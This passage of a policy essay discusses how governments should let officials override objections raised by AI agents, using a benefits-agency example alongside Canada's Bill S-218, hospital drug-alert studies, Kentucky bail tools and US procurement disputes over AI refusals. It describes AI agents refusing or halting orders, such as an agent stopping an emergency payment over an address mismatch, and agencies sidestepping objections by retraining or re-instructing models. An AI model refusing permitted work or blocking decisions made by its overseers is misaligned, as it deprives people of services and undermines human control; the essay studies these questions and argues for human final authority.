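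A deadline can also encourage a rush. A manager who expects the override to lapse on Friday may send every remaining notice on Thursday, and the register would show the jump only after the letters had gone out. A weekly limit on the agency's notices, fixed when the minister signs, would do more to prevent such a rush.

### A single irreversible act

An expiry date can prevent only the harm that would have come after it. Suppose an override would make a debtor wrongly pay £40 a month for 24 months. If the override expires after three months and collection stops, the debtor avoids 21 of the 24 payments, and the agency can refund the other three. If all the harm happens on the first day, even a one-week limit prevents none of it.

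Suppose the benefits agency orders its agent to delete old payslips to save storage costs, and the agent objects that people need them for their appeals. The minister overrides the objection for a single day. The agent deletes the payslips that afternoon, so the override does as much damage as one lasting five years. The short term might even have helped the minister win approval, because colleagues who would have questioned a long override saw no danger in one that lasted a day.

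When an irreversible act can be delayed, the agency can use the time before the override expires as a waiting period. It could move the payslips to cheap storage for 90 days, then delete them only if someone approves the deletion again. By then several debtors will probably have asked for their records. The agency pays a little for storage but can still reverse its first decision during those 90 days.

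Opening a floodgate above a campsite can't be split up that way, so the protection has to come from requiring the second signature before the gate opens, whatever the expiry date.

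## Requiring larger majorities, reasons or a prior ruling

Getting a second signature takes an official a few minutes. Bill S-218, which Senator Peter Harder introduced in Canada's Senate in May 2025, would make overrides far more difficult. Under section 33 of the Charter, a government needs one sentence in a statute and an ordinary majority. The bill would also require the federal government to wait for a Supreme Court ruling, explain itself in writing and win a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons.

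### What Bill S-218 would require

The Senate of Canada's *Bill S-218* (2025) would add section 33.1 to the constitution. The section would bind only the federal Parliament, so nothing would change for the provinces.

A minister would have to introduce any bill containing an override in the Commons. The Supreme Court would first have to find that the law infringes a Charter right. The government would not need to wait for a lawsuit, because it can refer a draft bill to the Court for an opinion. Harder, in *Second reading of Bill S-218*, adds that the bill's wording would have to match the text the Court had examined.

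The override bill would have to give reasons in its preamble. The minister would also have to table a statement of the bill's effects on rights, explaining why the government cannot justify the infringement under section 1, the clause that permits reasonable limits. Neither House could limit the time for debate or examine the bill in a Committee of the Whole, which includes all members. A smaller committee would therefore normally study the bill and could hear experts.

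The final Commons vote would require the agreement of two-thirds of all members, not just those present. The House has 343 seats, so the government would need 229 votes. (Harder told the Senate it would need 227, apparently because he used 66 per cent.) The supporters would also have to include members of at least two recognized parties, which Harder describes as a check on a government large enough to reach two-thirds alone. But the text sets no minimum number from the second party, so a few defectors might be enough, and a coalition of two parties would meet the condition without any opposition votes.

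### The argument in the Senate

The bill is far from becoming law. According to Western Standard, it passed second reading in the Senate ten days before the Bill 21 judgment, which puts the vote on 17 November 2026. Second-reading debate had begun on 3 June 2025, according to the Parliament of Canada's *S-218*. The Senate still has to study the bill in committee and vote again before the Commons can consider it. The Canadian Bar Association supports the bill in principle (Carolino, 2025, *Canadian Bar Association welcomes Bill S-218's protections relating to notwithstanding clause*).

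Harder's strongest support comes from Peter Lougheed, the premier who had proposed the clause. Lougheed was unhappy with how Quebec and Saskatchewan had used it, and in a 1991 lecture he said legislatures should have to state the purpose of an override, pass it by 60 per cent and wait for a court ruling before using the clause. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association would go further and let courts review each use, but Harder thinks that might defeat the clause's original purpose.

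Senator Raymonde Saint-Germain made the fullest case against the bill in the Senate debate of 10 June 2025, recorded in *Constitution Act, 1982* (Senate of Canada, 2025). She objected to restricting Parliament on "speculative grounds" when no federal government had ever used the clause. This is her weakest point, both because Pierre Poilievre, then leader of the opposition, had promised in that spring's election campaign to use the clause for sentencing multiple murderers, and because it is easier to agree on limits before anyone has an override to defend.

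She is more persuasive about the two-party condition, which would write political parties into the constitution for the first time. A member's party is a poor guide to whether they will judge an override independently. Saint-Germain would prefer the Senate to adopt criteria for judging each case, such as whether the government wants to disadvantage a minority or silence its opponents. Such criteria are more flexible than a fixed majority, but senators would have to apply them to a government that denies these motives.

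Senator Denise Batters, quoted by Western Standard, argued that "fundamental decisions should be left to the public". This is an argument against making politicians wait for judges, but a weaker one against requiring a larger majority, since 229 members represent more of the public than 172 do.

The bill would also let ordinary majorities in both Houses repeal section 33.1, a gap that Harder left on purpose. Peter Hogg thought that a parliament could bind its successors on procedure, though not on the content of laws. He added that a procedural rule is fully effective only if it also governs its own repeal. Because section 33.1 would not, a government could repeal it and override rights soon afterwards. Harder expects embarrassment to deter governments from doing this, but embarrassment did not stop Alberta in 2025.

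### The same conditions in a benefits agency

The table turns each condition into a rule for AI objections.

| Condition in Bill S-218 | Rule for AI objections | Abuse it targets |
|---|---|---|
| A minister introduces the bill in the Commons | A named minister proposes any override that goes to a vote | A manager gets a friendly member to slip an override into another bill |
| The Supreme Court has found an infringement | A tribunal rules on the objection first | The minister acts before anyone can test her claim |
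| Reasons in the preamble | The override answers the particular objection | One stock sentence releases 40 batches |
| A statement of effects on rights | The minister states how many people could lose, how much, and what else she considered | Members vote without knowing the harm |
| No limits on debating time | Members get a guaranteed minimum time | The government rushes the vote through in an afternoon |
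| No Committee of the Whole | A small committee hears the auditor and someone who speaks for the people affected | Members hear only the agency's side |
| Two-thirds of members, from two parties | More than an ordinary majority, or some opposition votes | A governing party targets its opponents' supporters |

The statement of effects for the debt notices could be short. If the average doubtful demand is £600, the minister proposes to demand up to £5.22 million (8,700 × £600) that people may not owe. She would also have to explain why the agency can't ask those people for payslips first.

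The ban on time limits needs the most adjustment. It would have helped in Victoria, where the lower house had to finish debating the prison bill by 5 pm. But if nobody can end a debate, a few determined members can talk until the government gives up, which gives them more power than the two-thirds rule gives 115 members. Guaranteeing six hours of debate over at least two days, followed by a vote, would prevent both rushed debate and endless delay.

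### "The agent is mistaken" and "we will proceed anyway"

A minister may override the agent because she thinks its objection is wrong, or she may accept the objection and want to go ahead anyway. A rule that only requires "reasons" lets her avoid making clear which is the case.

Quebec's premier Robert Bourassa was unusually clear that he was limiting a real freedom when he overrode freedom of expression for the sign law of 1988. He called the decision extremely difficult and said that, when he had to choose between fundamental freedoms and collective rights, "I decided in favour of collective rights". Lougheed, by contrast, defended the clause because he thought legislatures, rather than courts, should decide whether a limit on a right is reasonable. On his view, a government could override a ruling because it believed the judges were wrong.

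Bill S-218's statement of effects allows only Bourassa's kind of reason, because the minister must explain why section 1 cannot justify the infringement. A minister who thinks section 1 can justify it, and that the Court was mistaken, has to argue against her own opinion. She could put her real view in the preamble, but a form for AI overrides should have one box for reasons to override a correct objection and another for reasons to think the objection is mistaken.

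The boxes have different consequences. If the minister writes that the agent misread the Benefits Act because Regulation 9 permits averaging, a tribunal can check her claim. If it finds that the agent was right, she has lost her only reason for the override, and it should end. A decision to proceed anyway can stand even if the agent was right. Suppose the minister agrees with the agent that it is harsh to send accurate notices to poor families in the week before Christmas, but proceeds because the agency will lose the right to collect the debts on 31 December. No tribunal can prove her wrong about which matters more, though voters may think she chose badly.

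The second box does not let her carry out an order she accepts is illegal, or expose other people to a danger the law doesn't allow.

Most officials will prefer to say the agent is mistaken, because that sounds better than admitting that they are accepting a harm. Some will tick both boxes, arguing that the agent is wrong and that the savings would justify the notices even if the agent were right. The rules can allow this as long as they give each reason separately. An official can still type a stock phrase into either box, but a false claim about Regulation 9 is easier to expose than a vague remark about the public interest.

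The distinction also helps in choosing between a ruling and a larger majority. A ruling is better when the dispute is about what Regulation 9 means, because 229 politicians are no better at reading it than one competent judge. Whether to send harsh but lawful letters at Christmas is a question for elected politicians, because voters can remove them from office.

### Waiting for a ruling

Suppose the minister must get a tribunal's ruling on income averaging before she can override the agent. If the tribunal finds that the agent misread the Act, the objection fails and she doesn't need an override. If it finds that the agent was right, she must appeal or ask the legislature to amend the Act. Requiring a ruling first would therefore make overrides almost unnecessary for legal objections, which is a good reason to require one wherever the order can wait.

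Ethical objections would still need an override after the ruling. A tribunal could establish how many poor families were on the mailing list, but it would have no special authority to decide whether to write to them at Christmas.

The main drawback of requiring a prior ruling is delay. Harder's proposal would require a finding by the Supreme Court, and the Bill 21 challenge took seven years to reach that court. A tribunal for AI objections would have to rule within perhaps ten working days. In the earlier example, 80 of the 200 objections a year remained after officials had checked the facts. At half a day each, the tribunal would need 40 sitting days a year. If it missed its deadline, the minister could use a provisional override, so the tribunal could not block an order by failing to rule.

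Sujit Choudhry and George Anderson, whom Harder quotes, argue that banning pre-emptive overrides also makes overrides politically harder, because a government has to confront a judgment against it. Quebec's sign law fits this claim. Its override followed a defeat in court and lasted one term, while pension overrides not prompted by a court defeat lasted for decades. But the comparison is only weak support, because a language law would have been controversial even without a court ruling.

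### The Endangered Species Committee

American conservation law requires a prior finding but also provides a way to avoid that requirement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, which was more than 80 per cent complete, because finishing it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish. Less than five months later, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior federal officials who can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act.

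Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* describes the ordinary procedure. A federal agency, state governor or permit applicant can ask for an exemption only after a government wildlife service has examined the project and found that it would jeopardize a species or damage the habitat it depends on. Committee members therefore know what harm they are being asked to accept. According to Texas Observer's *How Trump’s ‘God Squad’ Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas’ Gulf Coast*, earlier deliberations lasted days and included public comment from scientists, and the exemptions that followed were narrow.

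The other procedure is much shorter. If the defence secretary finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee must grant it. Nobody had used this power until March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requested an exemption for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico. The request covered "all" exploration and development under the federal offshore programme, as quoted in Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations*. The committee approved it unanimously on 31 March in a 17-minute meeting.

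Hegseth said the security threat was lawsuits by environmental groups, according to *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (Nilsen, 2026). The groups wanted slower ships and less seismic testing to protect the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. Hegseth argued that the lawsuits made companies reluctant to invest while the United States was at war with Iran and world oil supplies were short. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption procedure, rejected this argument in CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*, pointing out that companies had kept finding and extracting oil despite the lawsuits.

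Oil supply in wartime is a real security concern, but Parenteau's point seems decisive against an exemption this broad. Hegseth needed to show that the lawsuits were reducing production, and production had continued. The unanimous vote doesn't strengthen his case. Several members noted that the law required them to vote yes once he had made his finding, so Hegseth had in effect granted the exemption he wanted.

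Courts have offered challengers little help so far. A judge refused to stop the meeting, holding that the court lacked jurisdiction. In June, a federal judge dismissed another challenge, to a 2025 analysis by the federal fisheries service, finding the case moot because of the exemption (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

If the rules for AI objections include a security exception, someone outside the minister's department should certify the need for it. Otherwise a minister who wants an order carried out could certify that uncollected debts weaken the defence budget. The certificate should name the orders it covers and let members vote no. An override should also never make a debtor's case moot, because what the debtor owes still depends on whether the agent was right.

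### When a stricter rule does less harm

Suppose AI agents raise 100 objections, of which 70 are mistaken and 30 are sound. These numbers and the results of the two rules below are invented.

| | Easy rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken objections left standing, out of 70 | 5 | 40 |
| Sound objections overridden, out of 30 | 20 | 3 |

Let H again be the harm from one wrongful override and L the harm from one wrongly sustained objection. The easy rule costs 20H + 5L, and the strict rule costs 3H + 40L. The strict rule does less harm when

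20H + 5L > 3H + 40L, or 17H > 35L, or H > 2.06L.

The strict rule therefore does less harm than the easy rule only if the harm from a wrongful override (H) is more than about 2.1 times the harm from a wrongly sustained objection (L). For the debt notices, H is nine times L, so if L is one unit, the easy rule does 185 units of harm and the strict rule 67. If H and L are equal, the easy rule does less harm, with 25 units against 43.

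The strict rule in this example blocks wrongful overrides much more often than correct ones. It stops 17 of the 20 wrongful overrides (85 per cent) but only 35 of the 65 correct ones (54 per cent). A two-thirds vote may not be as selective. If it blocked both kinds at the same rate, it would leave 3.25 mistaken objections standing for every wrongful override it prevented (65 ÷ 20), and H would have to be more than 3.25 times L for the requirement to do more good than harm.

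The share of mistaken objections matters even more. In the next table, only that share changes and the error rates stay the same. Each figure is how many times L the harm H must be before the strict rule is better.

| Mistaken objections out of 100 | Strict rule tells overrides apart | Strict rule blocks both kinds at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 7.9 | 12.5 |

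With an agent that is wrong nine times out of ten, a supermajority rule that blocks good and bad overrides at the same rate would do more harm than the easy rule even for the debt notices, since 9 is less than 12.5. With a better agent, the strict rule could be worth having for minor matters too. A drafter who fixes a two-thirds rule today is guessing how accurate the systems the agency buys in five years will be, so the legislature should revisit the threshold as results accumulate in the override register.

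### Finland's five-sixths vote

Finland's border law suggests that even a very high threshold may not separate good overrides from bad ones. The law, in force since July 2024, lets border guards turn asylum seekers away and return them to Russia when the government decides that a foreign state is using migration as a weapon. ABC Color's *Finlandia prorroga dos años más la ley de devolución en caliente* (2026) explains that the government must make a specific decision each time, and can do so only if no other measure would be effective enough. Some of the opposition, officials and lawyers have criticised the law for breaching international asylum rules.

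The law was due to last one year. Extending it in June 2025 required at least five-sixths (83.3 per cent) of the votes, according to LB.ua's *Парламент Фінляндії продовжив надзвичайний стан на кордоні з РФ* (2025). Members approved the extension by 168 to 29, or 85.3 per cent, which Finance Minister Riikka Purra said was "barely" enough. In November 2026 they voted 170 to 19 to keep the law until the end of 2028. The opponents came from the Left Alliance and the Greens, according to LB.ua's *Фінляндія продовжила дію закону про безпеку кордону до кінця 2028 року* (2026).

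Support for the law grew even though border guards had never applied it by the time of the first extension, according to AFN's *Парламент Финляндии продлил действие закона о безопасности границ на 1,5 года*. The government had based its case for the law on border guard intelligence that it did not publish. Before the second extension, the interior ministry acknowledged that closing the crossings had been enough so far but said that conditions could change suddenly, in a statement quoted in ABC Color's *Finlandia prorrogará hasta 2028 la ley de devolución en caliente* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping an emergency power in reserve, but it does not address the lawyers' objections, because members can agree overwhelmingly about a threat without anyone having shown that the law is compatible with asylum rules.

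The threshold probably forced the government to seek votes from other parties and may have encouraged the limits on when guards can use the law, but it did not give asylum seekers a vote.

### Whether a minority, or the AI, would govern

If an override needs 229 of 343 votes, 115 members can block it by voting no or not voting. Under Finland's rule, 34 of 200 members could block it if everyone voted. Saint-Germain observes that Canada requires only simple majorities in both Houses even to amend its constitution, so it is odd to demand more for an override.

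The complaint is stronger when a supermajority rule protects an AI's objection than when it protects a court ruling. Such rules usually protect an arrangement that an earlier majority chose, but no majority has chosen an agent's ethical views. A small party could also trade its votes, agreeing to release the notices only if the government built a bridge in its leader's district.

An ordinary majority should therefore be enough to override an ethical objection for the first time, as it should be for a renewal. If overriding a legal objection required a supermajority, a minority could block an exception, but 172 members could still amend the Benefits Act. The requirement would mainly push the government towards an amendment, and a prior ruling would usually do that more easily.

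Requiring a larger majority is easiest to defend when a mistake would be both serious and permanent and the order can wait. An order to delete the payslips that thousands of debtors need for their appeals would qualify. Even then, the rules can let the minority delay the order but not veto it. Harder mentions a British precedent, the Parliament Act 1911, under which a bill could become law without the House of Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three consecutive sessions over at least two years.

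An override rule could require 229 votes during the first 30 days after an objection and 172 after that. A government with 180 seats could still delete the payslips, but it would have to wait a month or persuade 49 other members that the matter was urgent. During that month, a tribunal could rule and debtors could ask for copies. The agent's objection would delay the deletion, but neither the agent nor the members who agreed with it would have the final decision. The rules could still require a larger majority for each renewal of the override.

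In 1949 the British House of Commons used the 1911 procedure, without the consent of the Lords, to cut the delay to two sessions and one year. A government could likewise use its 180 votes to shorten the 30-day waiting period to three days just before a controversial override. Any reduction should therefore take effect only after the next election.

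## What happens when computer warnings are made harder to override

Supermajorities and waiting periods make overrides slower or more troublesome, in the hope that officials will drop the bad ones. Nobody appears to have measured whether this works for AI objections in government. But hospitals have studied something similar for years. Their doctors order drugs through software that warns them about risky prescriptions, and they override most of the warnings.

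### The hard-stop trial in Philadelphia

Warfarin stops blood from clotting, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. In 2010 he and his colleagues published a randomized trial of a "nearly hard stop" for the combination. The stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

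HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes a hard stop, a pop-up window that blocked an antibiotic order unless the clinician either recorded that the drug was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or phoned the pharmacist. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either to the hard stop or to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber.

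| | Hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 | 128 |
| Patients with delayed treatment | 4 | None reported |

At the usual rate, clinicians would have heeded about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the hard stop changed roughly 85 decisions. It also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, some for as long as three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, six months into a planned seven.

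At first, the board was so sure the hard stop would work that it feared withholding it from half the clinicians might be unethical. It allowed the trial only if someone monitored the patients for harm. That monitoring uncovered the delays. Without it, the hospitals might have noticed only that prescribing had improved fourfold.

Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm, so the board's decision looks cautious. The trial doesn't prove that the hard stop did any good, however, because the researchers counted reorders within ten minutes rather than bleeding. They may also have missed prescriptions that were changed after a pharmacist called. Some patients, including some with HIV, properly receive both drugs, so whether one delayed patient for every 21 changed decisions is a good result depends on what proportion of those 21 prescriptions were dangerous. The published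 results don't give that proportion. They therefore can't settle whether friction blocks bad overrides more often than good ones, which the earlier comparison of easy and strict rules depended on.

### Smaller obstacles

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested a weaker obstacle in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, which studied prescriptions that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some clinicians had to respond to an alert, while others saw a commercial alert that needed no response. The compulsory response made no detectable difference. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The two trials involved different drugs, but the most likely reason for their different results is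 that phoning a pharmacist takes several minutes, while clicking a button takes a second.

Records from a hospital with three levels of alert support the same conclusion. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. The hospital did not assign the levels at random. Wrong doses mostly triggered warnings, for example, while a doubtful reason for prescribing a drug triggered only a reminder. Doctors may therefore have reacted partly to the seriousness of the mistake, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 97 per cent to 1.

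Mild alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing, including all four that tested only passive alerts. But most of the studies were weak, and only 8 of the 13 randomized trials found an improvement.

### Overriding by habit

Doctors override roughly 80 to 90 per cent of drug interaction warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the average at 79.8 per cent in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90 per cent.

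Doctors may be right to override most of the warnings, so those rates don't prove that they are careless. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent in one study to over 90 per cent in another. The usual explanation, "alert fatigue", is poorly defined. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one explained how to measure alert fatigue. The paper recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, which a raw override rate can't show.

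*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) offers more direct evidence of habit. The study followed 1,152 doctors in Singapore from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if left in too long. The doctors dismissed 91.2 per cent of 66,049 alerts, most of them within three seconds. The average time they spent on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

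Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score between 0 and 1, which they updated after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (action − old score).

The action is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if she deals with it, and α sets how fast the habit forms. If α is 0.05 and a doctor starts with a score of 0, ten dismissals in a row raise her score to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95. Dealing with one alert then lowers it only to 0.91. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between doctors.

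The score summarises what a doctor did but doesn't show why. The alert reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record until someone dealt with it, which produced about 35 alerts per patient. Many dismissals may have come from doctors who planned to act later or thought a colleague was responsible. The fall in reading time is stronger evidence of habit, though someone who has seen the same message 59 times has little need to read it again.

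Doctors of every rank, from interns to senior specialists, dismissed alerts in this way, so giving the decision to someone more senior may not stop this. More alerts seem to make the problem worse. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* found that overrides at one hospital increased over 18 months, and increased more among doctors who received more alerts. False alarms are especially damaging. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, they can make overriding automatic, so that doctors miss the true warnings. Reducing the number of alerts later may not restore attention, since the 2024 review found high override rates even at hospitals that had reduced it substantially.

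### What people write when asked for a reason

Asking staff why they overrode a warning often produces little information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7 per cent of them, nobody selected a reason, so the field was apparently optional. In another 43.3 per cent, the reason selected was "physician approved override", which repeats that an override took place. Staff typed their own explanation 13,461 times, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

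People can also give a sensible reason for a bad decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. For 380 of the 496, doctors had chosen one of three sensible reasons from a list: they would monitor the patient, they would adjust the dose, or the patient had already tolerated the combination. Even if the remaining 116 overrides were all inappropriate, at least 42 of the inappropriate overrides came with a sensible reason. Doctors chose "other" 98 times and explained what they meant in only 18 of those cases.

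Making the reason compulsory doesn't solve this. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to choose a reason to override it, and they still overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they promised to do something later, such as measure the blood pressure again, read the patient's chart or talk to the patient. The study had no comparison group that could override without a reason, so it can't show whether the requirement changed any decisions. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, compulsory justification for serious alerts has proved feasible only in single-site studies.

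The doctors in the blood pressure study also typed 98 comments, which were more useful than the menu choices. Some said the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that another doctor was responsible, or that the alert disrupted their work. A hospital can act on complaints like these. It could also check the 650 promises, for instance by looking for a second blood pressure reading a month later.

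Similarly, if a benefits minister overrides an objection and promises to "keep these debts under review", the override register should record who will review them and on what date.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky tried the same requirement on judges. Its courts use a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A 2011 law said that defendants with low or moderate scores should go free without paying cash bail. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* explains that judges could always override this recommendation but had to give a reason.

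The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared by early 2016. Ashley Spalding, research director at a Kentucky policy institute, told the outlet that judges often disregarded the tool. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Kentucky's experience is weak evidence about the effect of requiring reasons, because the same law introduced both the recommendation and the requirement. Judges may also have lost faith in the tool, whose scores The Intercept describes as often inaccurate. Still, the requirement did not prevent the decline, as one would expect if nobody checks the reasons. We can't tell from Kentucky whether requiring a supervisor's approval would have worked better.

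Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. The Intercept cites a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Because a judge could give a plausible reason for each override, the pattern would appear only when somebody compared the groups. An auditor of AI overrides should make the same comparison among debtors.

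Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, notes that pretrial officers, as well as judges, can override the tool's recommendation. A benefits agency could have a similar problem if a clerk edited income records before the AI agent checked them. The agent might then find nothing to object to, and the register would show no override.

Kentucky later took some bail decisions away from judges. Since January 2017, pretrial staff have had to check whether each defendant qualifies for release under a fixed protocol. They contact a judge for a bail decision only if the defendant doesn't qualify (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026). This prevents judges from ignoring the tool out of habit, but it also prevents them from detaining someone who qualifies but is dangerous.

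### From the hospital ward to the ministry

A doctor may spend two seconds on a catheter alert before moving to the next patient. The benefits minister has days to consider 8,700 doubtful notices, and her department's lawyers will help her answer the objection. She is less likely to override by reflex, and she won't enter obvious nonsense like "Gjgfh" or "CCCC" as her reason in a public register. But her lawyers can make a bad reason look respectable, and a court might need weeks to find the flaw in a ten-page memo about Regulation 9.

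The motives of doctors and ministers differ even more. A doctor usually gains nothing from giving a patient a dangerous combination of drugs, so a small obstacle may be enough to make her reconsider. But a minister who has promised savings wants the notices sent. A phone call won't deter her, though the prospect of a tribunal ruling against her might. The hospital studies are mostly about inattention, so they provide little evidence on how to restrain an official with something to gain.

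The warnings also differ in how specific they are. The catheter alert repeated the same general guideline each time, whereas the agent's objection gives the minister the number of doubtful debts and the section of the Benefits Act they may breach. People may pay more attention to a specific objection, at least until they have seen many that were wrong.

The evidence therefore applies best to the agency's managers and clerks, who might handle dozens of objections a day about mismatched employers or missing payslips. Some will want to meet a collection target, but most, like busy doctors, will mainly want to clear the queue.

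### Using friction in the benefits agency

How hard an objection is to override should depend on how often that kind of objection is right and on the harm at stake. Suppose reviewers find that the agent is right in 2 of every 100 objections about misspelled street names and 60 of every 100 about mismatched employers. If clerks need a supervisor's approval to override either kind, they will spend most of their effort on street names and learn to see objections as usually a nuisance. It would be better to let clerks dismiss street-name objections with a click, have an auditor check a sample of them, and require a supervisor's approval only for overriding employer objections.

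A system that makes overrides harder also needs a quick way to override in urgent cases, and somebody has to check that people use it. The Philadelphia hard stop had two ways around it, and four patients still waited for their drugs. In the agency, the agent might halt an emergency payment because the claimant's new address doesn't match her old file. The clerk could override the objection by phoning a supervisor, but if the line is busy he might move on to another case. The family could then go without money for three days, and the register would have no entry because nobody overrode the objection. A reviewer should look at every halted emergency payment within a few hours, whether or not anyone has asked for an override.

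Strom told HealthExec that hospitals should evaluate such systems as they would a drug, because both can have side effects. An agency with 40 offices could test a new override rule this way before adopting it everywhere. For six months, clerks in 20 randomly chosen offices could override employer objections with a click, while clerks in the other 20 would need a supervisor's approval. Reviewers who didn't know which rule an office followed would then judge samples of the objections that clerks overrode and those they let stand. That would show whether supervisors blocked bad overrides more often than good ones. Ministers sign too few overrides for a trial like this, so the rules for them will have to be based on weaker evidence.

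## Replacing or retraining the AI instead of overriding it

The harder it is to override an AI, the more an agency gains by finding one that doesn't object. The benefits minister could override the agent by publishing her reasons, accepting an expiry date and waiting for a tribunal, or her department could ask the supplier for a version that sends the 8,700 doubtful notices without stopping. With the new version, nobody signs anything, the override register stays empty, and the recipients get the same letters.

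The agency may not need a new version of the agent. It could shorten the list of orders that trigger the agent's legal checks, or add a line to the agent's standing instructions: "Assume that Regulation 9 permits averaging." That line has the same effect as the minister's override, but it never expires, and a clerk can add it in seconds without the ministerial signature that even a blanket override carries.

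### The Pentagon and usage limits

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Defense Department, told its staff to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. It also wanted new models in service within 30 days of public release, and systems whose components staff could replace "at commercial velocity". The department wanted to keep ahead of its adversaries, but these arrangements also make it easier to drop a model that refuses too much.

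The memo soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Anthropic had held a two-year agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, since July 2025. The company said its Pentagon contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop those limits. On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued over both actions in federal court in California. As of 10 March it also planned to challenge a second designation, made under a different statute, in a federal appeals court in Washington.

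The two sides were arguing about contract terms, and Tillipman's account mentions no order that Claude had refused, so the dispute is not an example of a government replacing an AI because it objected. Other suppliers can still see from it that insisting on a limit may put their contracts at risk. In June the president issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A supplier that fears for its contract can make its next model object less without anyone asking it to. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, head of the rival OpenAI, predicting that at least one competitor would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

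Replacing a model can still be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to that report, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a substitute was ready. That dependence limits how fast a government can avoid an objection by changing suppliers, but it may not last. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A benefits agency that needs only a system to calculate debts and send letters could probably switch sooner than an army at war.

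### A ban on refusals, drafted and withdrawn

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause numbered 552.239-7001. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The definition of outputs included actions, so it could have covered sending a debt notice as well as writing one. But the supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

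The draft therefore treated refusals differently depending on their ground and on which part of the system produced them.

| | The supplier's policy forbids the task | The agent thinks the law forbids the task |
|---|---|---|
| A filter or setting outside the model causes the refusal | Banned, and the supplier can switch the filter off | Not banned by the wording |
| Training causes the refusal | Banned, but the supplier need not retrain the model | Not banned by the wording |

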